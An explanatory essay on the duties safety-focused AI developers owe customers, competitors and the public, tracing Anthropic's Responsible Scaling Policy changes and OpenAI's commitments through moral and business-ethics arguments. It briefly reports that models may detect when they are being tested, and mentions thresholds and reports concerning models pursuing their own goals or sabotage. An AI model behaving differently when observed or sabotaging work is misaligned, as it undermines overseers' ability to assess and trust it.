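# What safety-focused AI developers owe their customers, competitors and the public

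## What is a safety-focused AI developer, and to whom could it owe something?

A safety-focused AI developer is a company that builds advanced AI and publicly presents safety as one of its main purposes. The best-known examples are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and sell them to businesses and individuals while warning that the technology could do great harm. Both have also made many safety commitments, which are public statements that they will or will not do something to reduce risk. Disputes about these companies mostly concern what such commitments are worth. Critics ask whether a company may withdraw them when competition makes them hard to keep, and who is entitled to complain if it does.

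### How the companies describe themselves

Anthropic advertises "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier" on its home page, and its *Making AI systems you can rely on* introduces the firm as "an AI safety and research company". In a letter to prospective shareholders, excerpted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, its founders described "a deeply values-driven organization" that exists in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

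Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives reasons why people who worry about AI should build more of it. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human ability, so researchers need such systems to study them. Several safety techniques work only on large models, and researchers also have to watch how a technique behaves as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to supply the evidence. The post also concedes that this research might hasten the spread of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic reported that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had put safety research ahead of public release until the gap between Claude and public systems narrowed.

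A shorter version of the argument appears in the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour. Anthropic argues there that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. Lawfare reproduces the passage in which Anthropic calls its position "peculiar" and its strategy "a calculated bet". Someone who doubts that powerful AI is inevitable, or who thinks that one more well-funded competitor brings it sooner, has far less reason to accept the argument.

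OpenAI's early promises went further in some respects. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did.

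OpenAI's emphasis has since moved. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the wording in the organisation's tax filings and found that the 2024 version no longer mentioned safety. Gioino (2026) linked the deletion to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company and to concern that safety would now give way to profit. The deletion is a smaller change than it looks, because the Charter has stated the mission in nearly the same words as the remaining sentence since 2018, and mentions safety in the sentence that follows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a larger change in April 2026. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety is not among the headings, though under them he accepted a responsibility to minimise harm and to err on the side of caution. heise's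 *OpenAI redefines its mission* compares the principles with the Charter and likewise points to a stronger focus on economic and social questions. Still, OpenAI maintains that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". OpenAI is a less clear case of a safety-focused developer than Anthropic, but it has promised enough about safety to face the same questions.

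Two other developers resemble them. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and it publishes a safety policy. But it is part of a group that built its business on advertising. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and announced that its only goal and product would be a safe superintelligence, which left it without customers in the meantime.

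### Researcher, seller, rule-maker and rival

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column on the prospectus for the company's initial public offering. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview for Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that most of its revenue came through the API (application programming interface), which lets other companies send requests to a model from their own software and pay by use. A coding assistant or a legal research tool may therefore run on Claude under its own brand.

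The developer places safeguards between such a customer's request and the model's answer. A classifier, a separate AI system, checks requests or answers for a forbidden subject, such as making biological weapons. When the classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse to answer it or hand it to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a fallback. The developer decides which subjects to forbid, how sensitive to make the classifier and how much to tell the customer about a flag.

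The developer may also compete in its customers' markets. Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might compete with application startups "from time to time" in "select categories", and that startups and technology-oriented enterprises make up a significant portion of its customers. Customers can also become rivals through distillation, in which they train a competing model on outputs bought from the developer's stronger one.

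A safety-focused AI developer studies the dangers of AI, sells AI products, writes the rules for their use and competes with some of the people who must follow those rules. If it tightens a classifier or withdraws a model from certain buyers, it may both reduce a real risk and weaken a competitor, and an outsider who sees only the decision cannot tell which result the developer wanted.

Anthropic holds that the roles mostly support one another. In explaining its governance, it argued that public benefit does not conflict with commercial success in most day-to-day decisions, since revenue pays for the frontier models on which its safety research depends. Its statements to investors are more guarded. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company called safety work "resource-intensive", said that it must divide limited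 funds between computing power, talent and safety, and described the returns on safety spending as unclear. Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety. It had said earlier that safety work received roughly 6% of its computing power for AI research in one sampled July week, but this figure is hard to judge without the same figure from its rivals. Anthropic also told investors it believes that "the market will reward" trustworthy systems, though a safety commitment matters most when the market does not reward them.

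Some developers have tried to prepare for those cases through their corporate form. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The law does not fix how much weight the purpose gets, and the purpose can be very broad. In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic undertook to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", wording that does not include the word "safety". A body of outside trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board, while the seven founders jointly control a share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. The Los Angeles Times considers what would happen in a conflict between trustees and founders one of the less clear parts of the design, and thezvi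 concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and since its restructuring in 2025 a nonprofit foundation has controlled the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation. The existence of these structures does not establish whether anyone can use them to hold a company to its purpose.

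### Where developers make promises

Mission statements and marketing are the least binding of a developer's commitments. A phrase like "safety at the frontier" is too vague for anyone to prove that a company broke it, although consumer-protection law does cover specific factual claims in advertising. OpenAI used firmer language in its Charter ("we commit") and declared a fiduciary duty to humanity, which in law means a duty to put someone else's interests first. But humanity at large cannot sue OpenAI for breaching that duty.

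A safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, is more specific. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), first published in September 2023 and rewritten as version 3.0 in February 2026. In the 2026 version, Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and its promises vary in strength. It "commit[s]" to certain governance measures, but says the goals in its safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". It also makes recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anyone who accuses Anthropic of breaking the policy must therefore first check whether the passage in question states a commitment, a goal or a recommendation.

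Besides the RSP, Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. On its page of voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it uses this framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier models, and with other regulation. The two documents overlap a great deal, but departing from the compliance framework may be illegal, whereas departing from the RSP may only break a promise.

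Other documents mainly report facts rather than make promises. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Readers rely on the developer to report accurately and not to leave out bad results. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, a public assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months. But the RSP also commits Anthropic to keeping its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or else tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations.

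Promises to governments are often less binding than they sound. Anthropic's list of voluntary commitments includes the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, and pledges on elections, child safety and extremist content. Breaking such a pledge carries no penalty of its own. Testimony about future plans is similar. Knowingly lying to the US Congress about a material fact is a crime, but an executive who describes a plan in good faith does not commit one by later abandoning it.

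Terms of service are contracts, so the developer's promises in them are enforceable like those in any other contract. By Anthropic's own summary of its terms, customers keep the rights to their inputs and own their outputs, and Anthropic treats their content as confidential. But the developer drafts the terms, and suppliers of online services commonly reserve the right to change what they supply. US securities law, rather than contract, makes a company liable for materially false or misleading statements in a prospectus. That may explain why Anthropic states its mission so carefully in its prospectus. The Los Angeles Times counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the document, where Anthropic also warns that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose".

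### Customers, competitors and the public

A customer's most concrete interest is in getting the model it pays for. A company that builds its product on an API cannot inspect the model behind it. If the developer weakens the answers, or passes some requests to a smaller model without notice, the customer may notice only that its own product has become worse. Many of Anthropic's customers have some power because they have no long-term contract and can stop spending at any time, but they can't use that power to respond to a problem they haven't noticed.

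Competitors have an interest in continued supply on the same terms as others. *A Week of Confrontation* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) describes the case of Windsurf, a coding app that relied heavily on Claude. When OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf in 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to the more advanced Claude models. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," said Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. Windsurf was a customer that stood to become part of a rival, which shows that a firm's claims on a developer can quickly change from those of a customer to those of a competitor.

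Members of the public may have no purchase or contract with a developer, but they have an interest in not suffering a disaster, a possibility that developers themselves take seriously. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The public cannot opt out of that risk and depends on the developer for most of what it knows about it. The developer's own knowledge is also limited. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors its models may detect when staff are testing them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

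### Legal, contractual and moral duties

The duties that these groups might claim have different sources. A legal duty, in the narrow sense, comes from a statute, a regulation or the general law, and binds a developer whether or not it agreed. SB 53 and the law against deceiving consumers both create such duties. A contractual duty comes from an agreement and is enforceable in court, but generally only by the parties, so a promise of confidentiality to one customer gives a competitor or a bystander no claim. A moral duty holds whether or not any court would enforce it. People ordinarily think that companies, like persons, should keep their word, should not deceive, and should not expose others to serious danger without good reason. Anthropic has accepted a broad moral duty, writing that companies building AI have a responsibility to help ensure that it "serves the public good, not just their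 own interests".

A developer can have one of these duties without the others, as OpenAI's pledge to stop competing shows. Suppose a careful rival had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, the typical trigger named in OpenAI's Charter, and OpenAI kept competing. The rival would probably have no contract to sue on, since OpenAI left the details to later case-by-case agreements. No statute requires a company to help a competitor, and agreements between rivals to stop competing are themselves risky under competition law. The remaining complaint would be a moral one, that OpenAI had broken its word on a matter of great importance. Its strength would depend on who had relied on the pledge and whether OpenAI had openly withdrawn it beforehand.

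## Does calling itself a safety institution give a company extra duties?

What a company says about itself can give it duties its competitors don't have, as OpenAI's pledge to stop competing suggests. People who think safety-focused developers have such duties point to the companies' promises, the people who rely on them, the benefits of a reputation for safety, and the power that comes with controlling an important technology. The argument from power, though, applies equally to a developer that has never mentioned safety.

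### Promises to nobody in particular

Philosophers disagree about why promises bind. T. M. Scanlon's account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) suits companies well, because it does not require anyone to say the words "I promise". For Scanlon, a promise-breaker wrongs people by leading them to expect something and then letting them down. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reproduces, has six conditions. For a company and a member of the public, they come to this:

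1. The company freely and deliberately leads the person to expect that it will do a certain thing, unless the person agrees to let it off.
2. It knows that the person wants to be sure of this.
3. It is trying to make the person sure, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
4. The person knows that the company has these aims and beliefs.
5. The company wants the person to know this, and knows that the person does.
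6. The person knows that the company knows and wants all this.

If all six hold, the company must do the thing, unless the person releases it or it has some special justification.

A mission statement usually doesn't count as a promise, because nobody can say exactly what it commits the company to do. *Brand as Promise* (2022) argues, by contrast, that a brand consists partly of binding expectations, and that a company that betrays them does something close to breaking a promise. Volvo, for instance, has deliberately taught buyers to expect safe cars. But the article concedes that buyers may understand "safe" in several ways. This problem is worse for AI, because a developer that advertises safety might mean that its model keeps data confidential, that it refuses to help criminals, or that it will not contribute to human extinction.

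A specific safety commitment does better. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its RSP to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). It published the pledge at least partly to reassure people, which largely meets the first three conditions. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", in an exchange reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. However, Anthropic had reserved the right to revise the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change from inside the company, makes this point in his defence of it, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), but also admits that it had "been easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself. A careful reader could therefore expect Anthropic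 to pause while the policy was in force, but could not be sure that Anthropic would keep the policy.

The last three conditions require mutual knowledge, which most of the public lacks. Someone who has never heard of the RSP cannot know what Anthropic meant by it. By contrast, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he adds that they told him to hold Anthropic accountable for it. If those employees could speak for the company, Habryka comes close to meeting all six conditions. So on Scanlon's account, a public pledge is more like many separate promises, each to a person who knew of it and wanted the assurance, than one promise to humanity. It is then unclear how the company could be released from its pledge,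 since no one can release it on everybody's behalf.

Where the conditions fail, the company may still owe something under Scanlon's weaker principles for people who create expectations without promising. *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of Pomona College lecture notes, explains that these principles can allow a person to give a warning instead of doing what others expected. Much of the dispute over safety pledges depends on which kind of principle applies. If Anthropic had only created an expectation, honestly announcing a change of course might discharge its duty. If it had promised, changing course would still break the promise, though announcing the change would be better than silence.

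On Scanlon's account, a company that nobody believes seems unable to make a binding promise, because the third condition requires good reason to believe that the assurance has worked. Scanlon discusses a similar case, a "profligate pal" who has broken too many promises for his friends to trust him. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, thinks Scanlon's theory wrongly denies some people the ability to bind themselves, and proposes a modified version that avoids this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in Anthropic's RSP. On a strict reading of Scanlon, Anthropic owed him nothing, and a developer could escape its duties by breaking its word often enough, which can't be right.

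John Rawls's account avoids this result. For Rawls, promising is a social practice with rules, and anyone who has willingly taken the benefits of a just practice has to follow them. Scanlon objected that this misidentifies who is harmed, because a broken promise mainly wrongs the person who received it. But Rawls's answer looks more natural when the pledge is made to the whole public. thezvi complains that Anthropic's reversal made later trust and coordination harder, both among AI companies and between them and governments, a harm that extends to people who never read the RSP.

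### Reliance and benefit

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson treated a promise as an invitation to rely on someone, and on this kind of view a breach wrongs only people who lose something by it. Fewer people can then complain of a broken promise, but their complaints are more concrete. An engineer may have turned down another job to join a developer that promised caution. A donor who gave to a nonprofit AI laboratory because of its stated purpose received nothing in return except its commitment to that purpose. A customer may have built a product on one model instead of another, and a legislator may have put off a bill because the industry seemed to be regulating itself.

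Some of these people have stronger claims than others. The engineer can't recover the years already spent, whereas a customer without a long-term contract can usually leave, and probably chose the model for its performance anyway. thezvi writes that Anthropic knew people were making major life decisions on the understanding that it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and did nothing to correct them. He accepts that the company may never have strictly promised this. If he is right about what it knew, Anthropic had at least a duty to correct the impression, since it could easily have done so and the mistake was harming others.

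Reliance also affects what counts as making amends. A company can compensate an engineer or refund a donor, but it cannot compensate the public for a catastrophe. Members of the public who counted on a safeguard therefore need that safeguard, or another that works as well.

The argument from benefit is that a company takes on extra duties when it gains from its safety commitments. Habryka says that Anthropic's staff "benefitted hugely" from its Responsible Scaling Policy because it gave them social licence to work there and quietened their critics. thezvi describes something close to a bargain, in which many people who feared AI saw the pause pledge as a compromise that made it acceptable for Anthropic to go ahead in the meantime. A company that accepted the benefits of such a bargain and later withdrew its pledge would be treating its critics unfairly, even if none of them could show a financial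 loss.

Still, a company owes something extra for a benefit only if it got that benefit by calling itself a safety institution. If researchers join a developer because it does good safety research, and it does that research, they have received what they came for. Rawls's principle also covers only people who willingly take part in a fair practice, so anyone applying it here would have to show that voluntary safety pledges form such a practice. The argument is strongest against a company that benefits from the trust such pledges earn but leaves the work of keeping them to its competitors.

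### Power without a promise

A developer that decides who may use a powerful model, and for what, makes the kind of decisions that governments make in other fields. The people affected did not choose the developer and cannot vote it out. According to the argument from power, the developer therefore owes them reasons they can examine and some way to contest its decisions.

Much of the reasoning for extra duties comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who opposed corporate social responsibility. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he wrote that an executive who spends other people's money on social aims is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds. The executive acts as "legislator, executive and jurist" and becomes a kind of civil servant whom the public had no part in appointing. A safety-focused developer that withholds a model for the good of humanity, to its customers'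 disadvantage, fits this description fairly well.

Friedman concluded that elected governments should make such decisions and executives should go back to making money, which is not the conclusion most critics of AI companies want. So the argument may support public rules more than it supports conscientious companies. It also doesn't depend on whether a company talks about safety, so a large developer that never mentions it has as much to justify as Anthropic does, and a small safety laboratory with no product has much less.

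### Friedman's minimum

The case against extra duties can start with Friedman's view that executives work for the owners, who generally want as much money as possible within the "basic rules of the society". If that is all a company owes, calling itself a safety institution does not give it extra duties.

But Friedman's view leaves room for extra duties. The basic rules he expected companies to follow include "ethical custom" as well as law, and that custom surely includes keeping one's word. He also allowed that owners may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as a hospital or school, and that its managers must then pursue that purpose. A public benefit corporation falls somewhere between a hospital and an ordinary business. If its owners really want safety, its managers owe safety to them, though on this reasoning not to the public. Friedman also required companies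 to compete "without deception or fraud". He felt little indignation at firms that present self-interested decisions as social responsibility, but he admired owners who scorned the practice as "approaching fraud".

Slogans about a company's mission can fairly be defended as advertising that adults know how to discount. That defense is much weaker when a company says it has tested a model in a particular way or will withhold it under particular conditions, because readers have no reason to discount such statements and usually can't check them.

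### What companies owe their competitors

In his work on business ethics, the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath takes competition as seriously as Friedman did but asks more of companies. He starts from the fact that sellers would do better as a group if they all kept their prices high, yet each can gain by undercutting the others. Most everyday morality exists to get people out of situations like this, where the pursuit of individual gain leaves the group worse off. In a market, society deliberately keeps sellers in that situation by forbidding them to agree on prices, because buyers benefit and because competitive prices show how scarce things are. Heath concludes in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* that competitors have a limited exemption from ordinary moral rules. For example, a petrol station owner who is about to cut prices need not ask how he would feel if the station across the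 road did the same.

The exemption covers only strategies that serve the purpose of the market, which Heath takes to be efficiency. Economists call an outcome efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Markets reliably reach such outcomes only under strict conditions, including that buyers know what they are buying, no firm can dictate prices, and firms bear the costs they impose on others. A market failure occurs when a condition isn't met, and Heath's main rule is that companies must not exploit market failures. They must also obey the spirit of regulations, not just the letter, and must not oppose new rules that would correct a market failure.

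Heath gives the example of Hungarian paprika makers who, in 1994, ground old paint, much of it containing lead, into the spice to improve its colour. Buyers could not see the difference, and honest producers came under pressure to do the same. AI developers could face similar pressure, because customers cannot inspect a model and much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on people who are not its customers.

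On Heath's account, a developer may undercut its competitors, bargain hard and launch a product that ruins them, and it has no duty to advance their interests. Heath calls this "playing hardball" and contrasts it with "sharp practices" such as deceiving people or shifting costs onto them. A developer that hides defects from customers, or skips safety tests to release a model sooner, is engaging in sharp practices. The same seems true of one that invents a safety reason to exclude a rival, because it gains by misleading people rather than by offering a better product. Openly refusing to supply a rival is harder to classify, because the refusal may exploit market power if the company controls something the rival cannot get elsewhere.

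Heath also says that when a company behaves badly because its competitors do, their conduct may excuse its behavior but cannot justify it. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause pledge was partly different. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company held that falling behind less careful developers would itself be bad for safety. If true, that justifies dropping the pledge, but if the company's real worry was lost revenue, the pressure from competitors is at best an excuse.

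The main objections to Heath are that his rules forbid too little and that they ask too much. In *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, Endörfer and Larue (2024) imagine a grower of red apples who has no savings and starves when fashion turns to a competitor's blue ones. Heath's rules forbid nothing in this case because no market has failed. They also argue that the rules may ask too much in real markets, because managers cannot know what a perfectly competitive market would have produced. They would let companies make mutually beneficial deals, provided that they do not discriminate unjustly or exploit market failures that foreseeably cause serious harm. This revision agrees with Heath on catastrophic risk. It would matter more to a start-up that loses its business when its supplier launches a rival product, since the founder's ruin might count even if no market had failed. Neither version makes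 these duties depend on whether a company calls itself a safety institution.

### The same act by two companies

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have each built a model that could help an amateur break into hospital networks. Both know that adequate safeguards will take three more months, but they release their models immediately because competitors are close behind. Two years earlier, Alder published a commitment never to release such a model without adequate safeguards. Engineers joined Alder because of this commitment, and several hospitals chose Alder as their supplier. Birch has never said anything about safety.

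Both companies wrong the hospitals' patients by exposing them to a serious danger they did not accept and gain little from. Both also exploit a market failure in Heath's sense, since other people will bear much of the harm from an early release. Hiding the danger from their customers would also be deception. Birch cannot defend itself by saying it never promised anything, because the duty not to endanger strangers does not come from a promise.

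Only Alder breaks its word, so its engineers and the hospitals that chose it have a complaint that Birch's do not. Alder has also kept the staff and contracts that its commitment brought in. If it never meant to honour the commitment, it also deceived the engineers and hospitals from the beginning.

A change in the facts can affect one kind of wrong without affecting the other. Suppose both companies had excellent evidence before release that the model was harmless. Birch would then have done nothing wrong, but Alder would still owe an explanation to the people it had assured, unless its commitment allowed for such evidence. Or suppose the model was as dangerous as before, but Alder had withdrawn its commitment six months earlier. The hospitals could have found another supplier, and new recruits would have known what they were joining. Engineers who had already given up other jobs would have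 gained little from the notice, and the patients would have been in just as much danger.

Alder has committed an extra wrong, but it is not necessarily the worse company. It may have been much more careful than Birch for two years, and its commitment may have pushed others to be careful too. Someone comparing the two records should weigh the extra wrong along with everything else.

### Do higher standards punish candour?

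If people judge Alder more harshly than Birch, other companies may learn to keep quiet. Trellis' *Milton Friedman and social responsibility business* explains Friedman's related worry that responsible firms in general would face tighter constraints than their rivals and become less competitive. The worry is greater for AI developers because outsiders depend on them for information. Critics of a company that publishes a long account of its failed tests get most of their material from that account, so they would have very little to use if the company published nothing. Certain pledges can discourage candour even inside a company. A developer that has promised to pause when its model reaches a given level of danger has a reason to conclude that the model has not reached it.

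Part of the answer is to treat disclosures and promises differently. A developer makes no promise by reporting a failed test, and critics are wrong to attack it more fiercely than a competitor that hid the same result. But it is healthy for criticism to discourage some promises. Habryka thinks that the old RSP was unworkable, that Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it, and that people should still hold the company accountable. These opinions are consistent, because a company that expects to be held accountable for breaking its word will think harder before giving it, and the public is better off without assurances that no one intends to keep if doing so requires serious sacrifice.

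The objection still has some force, because some worthwhile promises will go unmade if only the companies that make them run any risk. Customers and legislators can reduce the problem by refusing to treat silence as reassurance. Applying the ordinary duties to everyone also helps, because Birch's silence then doesn't permit it to endanger people.

### What a charge of hypocrisy proves

Hypocrisy is a gap between a developer's words and its conduct, and that gap alone is little evidence of whether the words were true. A doctor who smokes can be right about smoking, and a developer that breaks its own safety rules can be right that the industry needs them. Legislators can examine the evidence for a law Anthropic recommends without settling whether Anthropic is sincere. Profit does not prove insincerity, because a company may sell more by being careful and also care about the result.

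A company's conduct is evidence about a policy when it reveals something outsiders could not otherwise learn. A developer knows better than anyone what a pause would cost it, so when it gives up a promise to pause, that is some evidence that companies cannot keep such promises alone. But a company that simply preferred the money would do the same. The first explanation suggests that governments should bind every developer at once, and the second that this developer's next promise deserves less trust.

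The character of a company's leaders also matters more when its policy depends largely on trust in them. thezvi reads Anthropic's new RSP as leaving people to decide whether they trust the company's leaders to choose well. On that reading, a record of abandoned assurances bears directly on whether the policy will protect anyone. That record would matter much less if an independent inspector could enforce the policy.

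Selective enforcement provides more direct evidence. Suppose a developer withholds its strongest model from a competitor, citing the danger of misuse, but sells it to a non-competitor with weaker security. Misuse then cannot be the whole explanation, even if the developer sincerely believes it is. The developer may have another legitimate reason, such as a fear that the competitor would copy the model through distillation, but then it should give that reason instead.

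## When may a developer change or drop a safety commitment?

A developer that writes rules for technology it has not yet built will get some of them wrong, and nobody gains from following a useless rule. But a safety commitment is worth little unless it holds when it becomes hard to keep, and that is also when the developer has a strong incentive to find fault with it. Anthropic's RSP is the best case to study because Anthropic has kept the main versions online and, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause, which it had once singled out for attention.

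### The 2023 promise

In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. For each level, Anthropic listed the security measures it needed before training such a model and the further safeguards it needed before releasing one. If it became able to build models before it could meet these requirements, Anthropic said it would stop making them more capable or delay their release.

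Anthropic also explained how a pause would work. It would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold. The tests were set to trigger early, so that Anthropic could stop training before a model became dangerous. If a test triggered and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would halt training and investigate. It could resume if the test proved too cautious, but only after writing better tests into the policy. If the model had already become dangerous, Anthropic would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model.

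From the start, Anthropic's board could change the company's Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, provided that Anthropic published the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be small. It foresaw a large loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as it could.

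Ordinary competition was no excuse for dropping a safety commitment. In a footnote on how to measure risk, Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models as part of the background danger, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It was not acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous just because others were. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the RSP and said that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

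### A wider exception in version 2

In version 2.0 of its policy, published in October 2024, Anthropic kept the promise to pause but changed many of the procedures around it. It reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter one led to rushed work. Because Anthropic admitted these problems when it announced the change, readers could judge the reason for themselves.

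Anthropic was less open about a new exception, which GovAI traces to the same version. Under the May 2025 wording, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

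This exception was far wider than the one for an extreme emergency. An ordinary competitor could trigger it, nobody had to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government before acting. The exception also reversed the 2023 footnote about other companies' models. Yet Anthropic put it in a footnote to a paragraph on procedure and left it out of its log of notable changes in version 2.0. Anthropic still called the RSP "a public commitment" not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards in the document's opening lines, so a reader who didn't reach the footnote would have been misled.

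Anthropic then made two smaller changes in the spring of 2025, as its models approached ASL-3. In March it withdrew its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It had already described the next thresholds, but it left the ASL-4 safeguards for a later update. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It put ASL-3 safeguards into effect the same month.

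Anthropic justified the May change by arguing that the main danger at ASL-3 was large numbers of people misusing a model to make weapons, and that these people were more likely to get past its safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy. That may well be right. But Anthropic made the change just before it would have had to meet the standard, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or acting for its own convenience.

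### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptably low. It also stopped listing safeguards for future levels, and it moved protection against theft by hostile states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were getting close to. Under version 2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold and kept the one for a model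 that could compress two years of AI progress into one. GovAI points out that Anthropic had previously defined the next threshold up this way. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 before the threshold required it, but after the change, reaching the old threshold would no longer oblige it to explain how it had dealt with such risks.

Anthropic kept much of the policy. It promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. It also kept a senior employee responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its own procedures. It added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals on which it will grade itself.

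The main structural change separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every developer should do. For models that could help experts create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the threat. Its much more demanding recommendation to the industry is that developers make a strong argument that even a well-funded group could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security good enough to resist states.

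In an appendix, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a "highly capable" model of its own, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument about theirs, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
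- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a serious effort to do as well, though not necessarily by delaying anything.

These commitments leave many cases uncovered. Both promises to delay require good evidence about competitors, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Neither applies if one competitor is close behind and careless, or if nobody can tell whether one is. Both also cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to speed up research, currently AI research in particular. Suppose a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon but could not transform AI research. The appendix would not commit Anthropic to delaying it, even if every competitor were years behind.

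### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and in the current appendix it adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. That is reassuring about its attitude, but any company can choose to pause, and the original commitment was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to choose. In version 3.2 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. In version 3.3 it rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which a model now reaches if it can replace the rare specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit.

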